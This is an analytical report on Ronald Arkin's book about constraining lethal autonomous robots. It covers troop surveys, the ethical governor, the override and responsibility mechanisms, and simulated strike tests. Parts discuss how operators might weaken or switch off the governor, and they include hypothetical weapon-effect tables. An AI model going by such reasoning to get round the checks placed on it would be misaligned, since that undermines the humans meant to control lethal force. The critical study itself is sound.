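# Ronald Arkin's Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots (2009) and its reception

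## The book and its evidence about soldiers and public opinion

*Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* is a 257-page book by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on how to make armed robots obey the laws of war. CRC Press published it in May 2009 under its Chapman and Hall imprint. The book is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Arkin regards their arrival as largely inevitable, and argues that software could one day make them follow the law more reliably than training and discipline make soldiers follow it. The book also presents a software design and a prototype that Arkin's laboratory ran in simulation.

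Arkin began the research behind the book in 2006 under a contract with the US Army Research Office, which funds basic research at universities. In his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), he listed two objectives: to gauge opinion on the use of lethal force by autonomous systems, and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller. Each led to a technical report in 2007, and the book grew out of both. Shortly before publication, however, Arkin described the book as only "loosely based" on the earlier report about the design. The publisher also lists the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Office of Naval Research and several defense contractors among the organizations Arkin had worked with.

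In the first five of the book's twelve chapters, Arkin traces the trend toward autonomy in weapons, then discusses human failings in battle, related philosophical work and public opinion. The other seven cover the engineering, with one chapter on a formalism for ethical control, two on what a lethal robot must represent and how, two on architecture and design options, one on example scenarios and one on the prototype. In *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis for the legal forum Just Security, Jiou Park points out that the engineering part starts from a hypothetical situation in which all the other necessary technologies exist. That is a large assumption, since those technologies include perception good enough to tell a fighter from a bystander.

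Several legal terms recur in this report. The laws of war, which lawyers usually call international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Discrimination, or distinction, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Military necessity requires that force serve a legitimate military purpose. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force in a given mission. The law draws on just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when war is justified and how combatants may fight it.

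Arkin's proposed robot runs on a hybrid deliberative/reactive architecture, software that combines slow planning with fast, direct responses to sensor data. The planning layer might choose a route while the reactive layer steers around an obstacle without waiting for a new plan. The two layers also exchange messages. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe a version in which a component that steps in against a proposed lethal action warns the operator and notifies the planning layer so that it can replan.

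### The thesis and its limits

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), an article drawn mainly from the book, Arkin is "convinced" that robots can behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though Arkin does not expect them to be perfectly ethical. Robots would meet this standard by following the laws of war better than soldiers do under comparable circumstances, ideally with no loss of military effectiveness. In 2008 Arkin had described the same idea to the New York Times as a "research hypothesis", which is more accurate because nobody had tested a robot against soldiers.

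Arkin is also cautious about timing. Park reports Arkin's estimate that robots able to find and engage targets unsupervised might work beside soldiers within twenty to thirty years, but this estimate concerns autonomy, not lawfulness. In a later article, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin thought better-than-human compliance attainable, "but not soon and not easily", and described the laboratory's own work as "baby-steps" that offered no fieldable solution. The claim about compliance applies chiefly under bounded morality, where a machine has to meet moral standards only in the narrow situations it was built for. The 2007 report was just as cautious. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quoted its conclusion that the first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision", and Arkin repeated the phrase in 2010. Arkin does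 not recommend war or armed robots as such, and called for national and international discussion of these weapons even if it ended in an outright ban.

### How soldiers behave

For the human side of his comparison, Arkin relies mainly on a survey of American troops in Iraq. The Office of the US Army Surgeon General had sent a Mental Health Advisory Team there, the fourth since the war began, at the commanding general's request. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the team worked from August 28 to October 3, 2006, and was asked to assess the troops' mental health, examine their care and recommend improvements. The questions about ethics were new. Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007) explains that commanders in Iraq had asked for them in order to improve training. In all, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered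 the survey.

The answers alarmed people outside robotics too. The torture figures in the table come from the Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the other figures are among the twelve findings that Arkin reproduces.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
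| Would allow torture to save the life of a comrade | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had met ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |
| Did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear not to mistreat non-combatants | over a quarter | a third |

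Across both services, 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and just under 10% reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants themselves. Troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report doing so. The loss of a team member was also associated with more violations.

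Most of these figures concern attitudes. "Did not agree" may include the undecided, so the 60% of Marines may not all have been people who would keep silent about a killing. The 10% figure concerns conduct, but only needless damage to Iraqi property and hitting or kicking. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) also includes stealing in its definition. The figure does not count unlawful killings, which a design for governing lethal force would have to prevent. Major General Gale Pollock, then the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that the troops were "not acting on those thoughts". That may be true of torture, but it cannot be true of the one in ten who reported mistreating someone or needlessly destroying property.

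Arkin supplements the evidence from Iraq with a study of Vietnam veterans, cited in the 2010 article. In that study, every man who had seen heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had witnessed atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. Because the measure counts witnesses together with participants, it shows how common atrocities were but not how many men took part. Arkin also collects explanations for war crimes from military and historical writers, including revenge for heavy losses, rapid turnover of commanders, dehumanizing names for the enemy, poor training, unclear orders, frustration, pressure for a high body count and pleasure in killing.

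Some of the same evidence also suggests a drawback to replacing soldiers with robots. Arkin cites a wartime interview study of 400 American soldiers in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. This is a failure from a commander's perspective, but it sometimes spared the people the soldiers could have shot. A robot would lack a soldier's rage, but it would also lack whatever stopped most of these men from firing, so its constraints would have to compensate.

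Arkin concludes from the record as a whole that it is "unrealistic to expect normal human beings" to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even after training. The Army drew a different lesson from the same survey. Harben reports that the team recommended ethics training based on the Army's existing "Soldiers' Rules", and that both the Army and the Marine Corps began developing it. The data give this view some support. If a third of Marines did not agree that their leaders had made the rule against mistreatment clear, then part of the problem was leadership, which an army can improve without replacing its soldiers with robots. Yet more than a quarter of the troops had received training and still met situations they could not resolve, which fits Arkin's pessimism. The survey was conducted only once, over about five weeks, so it cannot show how much the figures would have fallen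 with better training.

The evidence also fits the proposal poorly. The troops in the Iraq survey were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin sets such conflicts aside for the near term and focuses on wars between states and narrowly bounded situations. The best figures on human failure therefore come from a kind of war in which he does not propose to use the robots soon. The survey does not measure how often soldiers break the law in the settings where the robots might first replace them.

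The survey's main limitation is that it covered only human troops. It is good evidence that American troops in Iraq fell short of the law and that many of them doubted parts of it, but it cannot show whether a machine would fall short less often. A robot incapable of anger could still mistake a shovel for a rifle, and a questionnaire about attitudes does not measure such errors.

### Why a robot might do better

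Arkin needs further premises to conclude from human failures that robots could behave better, and the 2010 article gives six. The most persuasive concerns self-preservation. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed has a strong reason to fire first, because waiting may be fatal. A robot has no life to lose, so its designers can make it hold fire when identification is uncertain, and a commander can sacrifice it. This advantage depends more on design choices than on future inventions, although an army might be less willing to lose an expensive machine than Arkin assumes.

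Arkin also expects robots to judge without fear, anger or frustration. The Iraq survey is relevant here, because anger was associated with nearly double the rate of mistreatment. Arkin writes that robots also need not be vulnerable to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case in which this is thought to have played a part. But designers can also build a false expectation into a program, which will then apply it every time.

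In two more premises, Arkin predicts that robots will have better sensors than people do, such as through-wall radar and acoustic and seismic detectors, and that they will combine data from many sources faster than any person could before using lethal force. The last premise is that robots in mixed teams could monitor everyone's conduct on the battlefield and report infractions, and that their presence might itself deter some of them. Fewer than half of the surveyed troops were willing to report a team member for unethical behavior, which shows the need for such monitoring.

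Some of these premises also support alternatives to autonomous weapons. Better sensors and faster data fusion would also help a human who keeps the decision to fire, and a robot can monitor a platoon without carrying a weapon. Even the point about self-preservation applies to a remotely controlled robot, whose operator sits in safety. Arkin partly answers this in the 2010 article, where he notes documented abuses of Predator and Reaper drones under direct human control and cites writers on killing who hold that physical distance dulls the awareness of having killed a person. If they are right, moving the operator out of danger removes one cause of unlawful killing but strengthens another. The case for autonomy then depends on whether a machine's judgment is good enough to replace the operator's. Arkin counted the ability to tell combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems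 remaining".

### What people thought of the idea

The book's other data come from an opinion survey. Moshkina and Arkin, in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007), asked people online about three kinds of combatant: a human soldier, a robot that acts as an extension of a soldier and under that soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including decisions to kill. They recruited through robotics newsletters and conferences, internet discussion groups, Arkin's talks, and press coverage in outlets such as the Economist and Der Spiegel. Of the 517 people who responded, 430 gave sufficiently complete answers. Among these, 234 reported experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, while the 116 with none of these counted as the general public. Some respondents had more than one kind of experience.

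The survey's respondents were not a representative sample. Only 11% were women, 86% had a positive attitude toward robots, and all of them had chosen to take part. When Moshkina and Arkin wrote directly to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, 13 responded. They acknowledge that the sample does not fully represent the groups they meant to study, and they confine their statistical tests to the roboticists, whom they believed they had reached most evenly. Of the 87 people whose responses were too incomplete to use, 43% stopped at the start of the questions about acceptable roles for soldiers and robots, and another 24% stopped just after the consent form. Moshkina and Arkin attribute this mostly to discomfort with the subject. If that is correct, the results leave out some of the people most troubled by armed robots, and the published levels of acceptance are probably too high even for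 the people who began the survey.

In the survey Arkin's book reports, an average of 85% of respondents across six military roles accepted a human soldier, 73% a robot under a soldier's control and 51% an autonomous robot. Acceptance of autonomous robots varied by role, from 85% in reconnaissance to 40% in direct combat and 30% in crowd control. It fell to 33% when the questions turned to open warfare and covert operations and mentioned taking human life for the first time, with 56% of respondents disagreeing or strongly disagreeing with the use of autonomous robots. Policymakers and people with military experience were the most favorable, at 45% and 44%, and the general public the least, at 25%.

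The 56% who objected to killing by an autonomous robot did so even though Moshkina and Arkin had asked them to suppose that the robots follow the same laws of war and code of conduct as a human soldier. These respondents may have doubted that robots would comply, or they may have had an objection that compliance would not resolve. The survey cannot distinguish these two groups, and only the first would change their minds if Arkin's engineering succeeded.

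Other answers were more consistent with Arkin's project. Most respondents (66%) wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and only 2% wanted lower ones. This agrees with Arkin's aim of building robots that behave more ethically than soldiers, though the book's readers disagreed about whether that is enough. Most respondents (59%) also thought that a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, compared with 49% of policymakers. Moshkina and Arkin infer that respondents may care more about a robot's ethical behavior than about human control over it. This inference goes further than the answer supports, because a person can want robots to be able to refuse to kill and still object to letting them decide to kill.

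Opinion leaned against the project on harm to civilians, the central issue in Arkin's case. While 79% recognized saving soldiers' lives as a benefit, only 53% saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit, and 67% named the risk to civilians as a significant concern. In addition, 69% expected robots to make wars easier to start, against 5% who expected the opposite. Arkin's thesis does not address that worry because it mostly concerns conduct within war, not the decision to go to war. But robots that broke the law less often than soldiers in each engagement could still leave more civilians dead if they led governments into more wars.

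Most respondents also thought that robots should be bound by the laws of war (84%), the rules of engagement (76%), a general military code of conduct (70%) and additional moral standards (60%). Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people found a standard more applicable to robots the more concrete and specific it was. Arkin's design likewise takes its constraints chiefly from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

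## How the book turns the laws of war into constraints on a robot

Arkin took rules that states and armies already recognize and worked out how software could enforce them. Like his thesis, these rules concern conduct during a war (*jus in bello* in just war theory), not the decision to start one (*jus ad bellum*), and they bind aggressor and defender alike. A robot built to this design would therefore fight for either side under the same restrictions, and nothing in its software would make it refuse to fight in an unjust war.

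Arkin thinks battlefield ethics is easier to program than everyday ethics because states have already written much of it down. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, argues that the laws of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid, so a programmer can manage with ordinary predicate logic, which deals in statements about things and their properties. Robots in health care or in close relationships with people would need deeper reasoning, better suited to deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The argument is plausible for a rule against attacking hospitals, which is close to a condition that software can check. It is less plausible for proportionality, since no treaty says how many civilian deaths are excessive for a given military gain.

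Arkin borrows the principle of double intention from the just war theorist Michael Walzer. The traditional principle of double effect excuses an attack that kills civilians if the attackers did not intend the deaths, even if they foresaw them, and the harm was proportionate. Walzer thought this too lenient, so his principle also requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths and to accept some risk themselves in doing so. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that, since a robot has no life to protect, it should value civilian lives above its own existence, and nobody could excuse a civilian death as the robot's self-defense. They admit that armies might not build robots this way. They also leave room for a robot to use force in defense of human soldiers, which brings back some of the pressure to shoot early.

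Arkin condenses these requirements into a four-step protocol:

1. People accept responsibility for the robot's use in advance.
2. They establish that the attack is militarily necessary.
3. The robot maximizes discrimination, gathering more information if it is unsure what it has found.
4. It uses the minimum force that will achieve the purpose.

### The formal rule

The formal part of the book starts from an idea common in robotics, that a behavior is a mapping from situations to responses. A behavior for avoiding obstacles, for instance, maps "wall ahead" onto "turn left". Arkin calls the set of everything the robot could do *P*, and writes ρ for the response that its behaviors produce in a given situation. Some members of *P* are lethal, and some of the lethal ones are unethical because they would violate the constraints. If *U* stands for this unethical lethal subset, every response that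 the robot carries out must satisfy

ρ ∉ *U*

When the robot's behaviors produce a response in *U*, the software replaces it with the null response, so the robot takes no action. Arkin and colleagues also allow the software to substitute an acceptable response.

The rule states what the software must achieve, but it gives no way to recognize a member of *U*, which is the hard part. It also covers only lethal responses, so hitting or kicking a civilian, which counted as mistreatment in the Iraq survey, lies outside *U*. Finally, the rule always permits inaction, which protects civilians the robot might otherwise shoot but does nothing for people it could have saved by firing.

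To decide whether a lethal response is acceptable, the software consults two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations come from the rules of engagement alone. If the prohibitions are F₁ to Fₘ and the obligations are O₁ to Oₙ, the robot may use lethal force only when

not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ), and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ)

A single applicable prohibition blocks an attack, whatever the obligations require. If no prohibition applies, the robot still needs at least one obligation to fire, such as an obligation to attack enemy tanks inside a designated kill zone. It must then find proportionate means. Arkin and colleagues require an obligation because "permissibility alone is inadequate". They want every killing to have a reason written by a human, so that an operator can read the list of obligations before the mission and know what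 the robot will attack.

The requirement keeps the robot from attacking a lawful target that nobody told it to attack. But the robot will fire whenever it finds an obligation, no prohibition and a proportionate means of attack, so it lacks a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy whom the law allows him to kill.

### What a constraint contains

Arkin's laboratory stored each constraint as a record. One of the records in the prototype protects cultural landmarks:

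| Field | Purpose | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Gives the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Activity | Shows whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | Names the rule for the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Explains the rule in words | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
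| Logical form | Gives the condition that the software tests | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

A seventh field classifies each constraint, for example under discrimination or proportionality, so that the software can process them in order.

Even this simple record changes the rule it encodes. The description bans attacks on cultural property, while the logical form more broadly bans attacks on any identified target near such property. The record also omits the exception in the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property, which waives the protection where military necessity imperatively requires it. Here the mistranslation errs toward caution and rules out some lawful targets, but an equally small error toward permissiveness could kill people. Arkin and colleagues note that badly written or conveyed rules of engagement have already contributed to needless deaths of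 soldiers and to violations of the law. They therefore assign responsibility both to whoever writes the rules and to whoever translates them into code, and they call for testing and verification before deployment.

Careful translation may not be enough. Discussing Arkin's book in the journal *Existenz*, Schieman argues that the laws of war are hard to follow because they are abstract and hierarchical, differ in kind, and use words whose meaning varies. One of Schieman's examples is counterinsurgency operations in which the rules of engagement often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical care. These attacks were legally defensible because the vehicles were not prohibited targets, but they defeated the purpose of protecting medical staff. A programmer writing this prohibition would have to choose whether the software tests for the medical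 emblem or for medical care, and the text of the law does not settle the choice. This is an objection to rule-following itself, so it applies even to a robot with a narrow mission. The best reply is that a narrow mission involves fewer such choices, and that lawyers can make them calmly in advance, while a soldier has to make them at a checkpoint.

### Who may change the rules

The robot's long-term memory holds the laws of war and the standing rules of engagement, which apply on every mission, and its short-term memory holds the prohibitions and obligations specific to one mission. Two people must act together, in a "two-key" procedure, to change the laws of war stored in long-term memory.

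Arkin's group also considered whether a commander should be able to set the constraints aside. Walzer distinguishes four attitudes to the laws of war: ignoring them to get better overall results, letting them erode as the cause seems more urgent, keeping them whatever the consequences, and overriding them only in the face of imminent catastrophe. Arkin and colleagues want the robot to keep the laws whatever the consequences, and would let only humans override them on grounds of catastrophe. So they reject the social scientist Perri 6's suggestion that machines might set aside their rules of engagement in certain emergencies.

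An operator can stop an attack alone, but an override that allows the robot to fire needs coded authorization from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The software shows the operator each constraint the attack would violate, and the operator must acknowledge them one by one. It then reports the override to higher authorities, and in the fullest version to military lawyers and international authorities. From that point the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, who takes full responsibility. Arkin and colleagues advise against using this function, and suggest that designers might do better to omit it, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

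The software combines both kinds of override with the governor's decision using an exclusive-or function, so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, this rule is dangerous. Suppose an operator vetoes an attack that the governor has permitted, and the governor then withdraws permission because the target has moved next to a hospital. If the veto signal is still on, it reverses the new decision from "do not fire" to "fire". A fielded system would have to cancel the override whenever the governor's decision changed, or handle vetoes separately.

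### Four components

Arkin adds four components to an ordinary robot architecture, and each acts at a different time. The responsibility advisor works before the mission and during overrides. Ethical behavioral control shapes the robot's behaviors so that they do not produce forbidden actions. The ethical governor checks any lethal action they produce just before the robot carries it out. The ethical adaptor responds after an attack has done unexpected harm.

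The governor is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a safe speed. It sits between the robot's behaviors and the hardware that executes them, so engineers could in principle add it to an existing robot. It provides a second check on every lethal action, but the check is not fully independent. If the sensors misidentify a farmer as a fighter, behavioral control and the governor will both start from that error, even if their logic is sound. Arkin's laboratory built prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor.

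### Responsibility for a robot's killings

The responsibility advisor is Arkin's answer to an objection from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for a war crime, and that a fully autonomous robot leaves no such person. In his view, it would be unfair to blame the programmers for decisions the machine makes by itself, or the commanding officer for decisions an officer cannot control, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow granted that robots might one day distinguish war crimes from legitimate force, so his objection would hold even if Arkin's engineering succeeded completely.

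Arkin and colleagues reply that armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx ship-defense gun, and that most people do not call these unethical. Anti-personnel land mines are the exception, but people object to them because they cannot distinguish combatants from civilians, not because nobody is responsible for them. Arkin and colleagues add that Sparrow overlooked the possibility of building a code of conduct into the robot. Their main answer is to make people accept responsibility explicitly.

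The prototype takes the operator through five steps before a mission. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, which a server checks. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The software presents the mission's obligations one at a time, each followed by related cases from the news, and the operator must accept every one. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the software passes the constraints to the governor.

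To test the prototype, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and tried to launch missions in two scenarios. One reproduced a 2006 incident in which Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The advisor displayed an obligation to fire on such targets and a prohibition on doing so near cultural property. The other scenario was based on video of an American Apache helicopter attacking three insurgents who were planting a bomb. After two had died, the pilot was told to kill the third, who was wounded. For a similar drone mission, the advisor displayed the relevant duties toward prisoners and under the laws of war. The test showed that the right text appeared on the screen, but it did not measure whether operators understood the text or gave different orders because of it. Arkin and colleagues left that to further experiments.

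A typed name shows who accepted responsibility, but Sparrow asks whether it would be fair to hold that person responsible. An operator may read every rule and still be unable to foresee that the robot will mistake a wedding for a gathering of troops. The better reply is that Arkin's robot should be more predictable than the machines Sparrow had in mind. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had earlier described a "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine learns, because its operator can no longer predict what it will do. Arkin and colleagues therefore keep methods such as neural networks out of the ethical components and rely on rules that people can read. A commander who deploys such a robot is more like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will go astray, and who is responsible for taking that risk.

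This reply weakens Sparrow's objection for a bounded mission but does not remove it. The ban on opaque learning covers the ethical components but not the perception they depend on. If a neural network identifies the targets, the commander can inspect every rule and still not know when the network will fail. Arkin and colleagues say it would be "naïve" to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility, and point out that even international courts find it hard to assign blame for human war crimes.

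### Guilt as a number

The ethical adaptor keeps a running total that Arkin's group calls guilt. The robot does not feel anything, as Arkin and colleagues make clear in a footnote. The total rises when operators criticize the robot's actions or when an attack does more damage than the robot had estimated. During a mission, it falls only if an operator intervenes.

They adapted the arithmetic from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which gives the probability that a person will feel guilty in a given situation. The adaptor computes an amount instead:

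Guilt = *a* × (β − θ), where β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

The four β terms count friendly casualties, non-combatant casualties, non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows, and damage to civilian buildings beyond the same limit. Each σ is a weight, τ adds criticism from operators, and θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions, so the same harm produces less guilt in them.

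In one simulated scenario, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians will suffer. Ground forces then find two dead non-combatants, and a civilian building is badly damaged. With *a* at 0.75 and weights of 1 for each non-combatant death, 50 for the unexpected casualties and 25 for the unexpected damage, the guilt is 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100. As guilt rises, the robot loses its weapons in stages, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum it loses all of them, which makes the formal rule's set of ethical lethal responses empty, and it can only do jobs such as reconnaissance until humans have reviewed what happened.

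Almost all of this guilt comes from the robot's faulty prediction. If it had correctly foreseen the same deaths and damage, and the target had been important enough to allow them, the total would have risen by only 1.5. The adaptor is best at catching a robot that misjudges its weapons' effects, and it would hardly restrain one that kills many civilians within its limits. In the same scenario, a friendly casualty carries infinite weight. Arkin and colleagues describe all these numbers as arbitrary placeholders, but an army would have to replace them with real ones, and the laws of war set no number of civilian deaths at which a robot should be disarmed.

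They also concede that the design has no model of compassion, because there were no good psychological models to copy. They still argue that a robot that strictly obeys the law "does indeed exhibit compassion", because the law already contains a good deal of it. That stretches the word, since a machine can follow a rule protecting the wounded without having any of the compassion that may have moved legislators to write it.

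### Rules and moral judgment

In 2016 Sparrow made a broader objection, that ethics is not a ranked list of rules. Arkin's design does rank its rules, since a prohibition always overrides an obligation and the software weighs proportionality only after checking both. Anyone who claimed that such a robot was a moral agent would have to answer Sparrow, and labeling three of the four components "ethical" encourages that claim. But Arkin says he does not use "autonomy" in the philosopher's sense, which involves free will, and his thesis requires only that the robot break the law less often than soldiers do on a bounded mission. Sparrow's objection matters to that thesis mainly where applying the law requires judgment, as it does with proportionality. Even so, as Schieman grants, someone can follow the law and still act immorally.

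In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler constructed a situation in which a robot has two options, one of them clearly better, but no algorithm can work out which. Their argument rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop. The result refutes the idea that a machine could always find the morally right action. It hardly affects Arkin's governor, which tests a finite list of conditions against the available evidence and can always finish. If the governor cannot establish that an attack is lawful, it can refuse, though refusing does not help when inaction is the worse choice. The situation is artificial, as Englert and colleagues acknowledge, and a human who reasoned by a fixed procedure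 would be no better off.

Matthias raised a more practical difficulty in 2011, which applies even to the narrowest mission. A steam engine's governor serves the person running the engine, who does not want it to burst, but an ethical governor may work against its operator by blocking attacks that would help win the battle. The operator then has a reason to weaken it or switch it off. In Arkin's defense, an army's interests are wider than those of one operator in one battle, and armies do sometimes give up a military advantage to respect such limits. In the 2006 incident behind the cemetery scenario, American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters who were attending a funeral. The two-key rule and the automatic reports to lawyers also make it harder for one person to bypass the governor. But these safeguards offer little protection against an army that wants looser limits, because the army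 writes the rules of engagement and decides how certain the robot must be before it fires.

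## What the simulated tests showed

Arkin and colleagues built a prototype of the governor in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. They attached it to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that flew a set route in search of enemies. The aircraft had permission to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two designated kill zones. They deliberately made it try to attack every enemy it identified by default, so any restraint in the runs came from the governor. A fielded robot would probably also have ethical behavioral control, which should keep many unlawful attacks from reaching the governor.

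### How the governor checks an attack

When the aircraft's behaviors propose an attack, the governor first turns data from the sensors, the mission orders and outside intelligence into short logical statements, such as "target is within a kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these statements for each proposed action, so a permission does not carry over when the scene changes.

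The robot must also have identified the target with enough certainty. In the design, the perception system labels each object, for example as a combatant or a non-combatant, and gives the label a certainty, λ. Humans set a minimum certainty, τ, for each label before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, though it can maneuver for a better view.

The governor then tests the prohibitions and, if none applies, the obligations. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm reclassifies it as a non-combatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. An attack that passes both tests goes to a collateral damage estimator, which works as follows:

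1. It selects the most effective weapon against the target.
2. It tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target, and discards any that would violate a prohibition, for instance because the blast would damage a hospital.
3. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", which covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, friendly troops and the enemy. It keeps the position with the least.
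4. If that is still too much for the target's military necessity, or if no lawful position exists, it switches to a less effective weapon and searches again.
5. If it runs out of weapons, the governor blocks the attack.

After a block, the aircraft resumes its mission, and the governor reports which constraints failed.

The estimator minimizes harm for one weapon at a time and accepts the first weapon that passes, so it can approve a bomb that will kill a few civilians without checking whether a missile would kill none.

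The first version of the main algorithm also had a gap. The robot was to optimize proportionality and then engage the target, with no step for an attack whose expected harm stayed too high. The accompanying text makes clear that the governor should block such an attack, and Arkin and colleagues added the missing branch in a later version. They made this mistake in an algorithm of fewer than twenty lines, even though they knew what they meant. Translating a whole body of law into code would create many more chances for similar mistakes.

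### The invented numbers

The estimator needs to know what each weapon does. These are the figures that Arkin and colleagues made up for attacks on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
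| GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The radius for non-combatants is always twice the radius for combatants. A blast is equally dangerous to both, so the doubling is presumably a safety margin.

A second table sets how much civilian harm the governor may accept. It matches five levels of military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), with four levels of collateral damage (none, low, medium and high). Its values are also "purely hypothetical".

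| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor may accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Levels 3 and 4 have the same effect. At level 5 the table allows "high" damage, its top category, so there is no upper limit. Under the law, however, civilian harm can be excessive even when the target is very important. The table also doesn't define how many deaths separate low damage from medium, so somebody would have to decide that too.

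### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group published two of its test scenarios in the technical report on the governor. In one, loosely modeled on the 2006 incident in which American forces held their fire, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The behaviors propose an attack. The governor generates statements that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, is within the kill zone and is near a cemetery, which the software counts as a cultural landmark. These statements meet the condition of the cultural-property prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack and reports why, without going on to check the obligations or estimate the damage.

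In the other scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy in the second kill zone. A hospital stands just to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition blocks the attack, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies. The estimator searches for a release position for the GBU-12. Releasing it from some positions would damage the hospital, which a prohibition rules out, and from others would damage the apartment building, which is too much collateral damage for a target at necessity level 2. The software finds a position that spares both buildings, but the taxi's occupants may die. Since level 2 permits low collateral damage, the governor allows the attack.

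In one run, the soldiers were safe from every weapon because they were near the cemetery, but in the other, the convoy near the hospital was protected only from bombs that would damage the hospital. The law does not give cemeteries wider protection than hospitals. The difference apparently comes from how the programmers wrote the two conditions, and an operator reading the plain-language descriptions would be unlikely to notice it.

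A strike that spares a building can also harm the people inside. By the invented figures, the bomb damages buildings within 500 feet but can harm civilians within 2,000 feet. The estimator can account for this because it counts expected casualties as well as damage, and in this run it identified only the taxi's occupants as at risk. But if a rule protected only the hospital building, patients near its windows would be protected only by the proportionality estimate.

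The taxi is the harder case. The aircraft carried four Hellfires as well as two GBU-12s. If each missile had an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, firing all four would have succeeded about 59% of the time, and each would have endangered civilians only within 20 feet of its impact. The principle of double intention calls for a real effort to spare civilians, but the published algorithm stops before it evaluates the missiles. A commander who compared the options might still prefer the bomb for its 90% chance of success. The algorithm also searches over weapons and positions but not over time, so it cannot delay the strike for ten minutes to see whether the taxi drives away.

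The result also depends on the necessity level that humans set before the aircraft found the convoy. Arkin and colleagues call the necessity of targets in this mission area "relatively low" when they introduce the scenarios, and assign it level 2 on a five-point scale. When they describe the convoy attack, they call it "moderate", which could easily mean level 3, where medium collateral damage is permitted. If the estimator had found no position that spared the apartment building, the difference between levels 2 and 3 could have decided whether the governor allowed the attack. At level 5, the table would permit damage to the apartment building if there were no better position, and only the hospital would remain protected.

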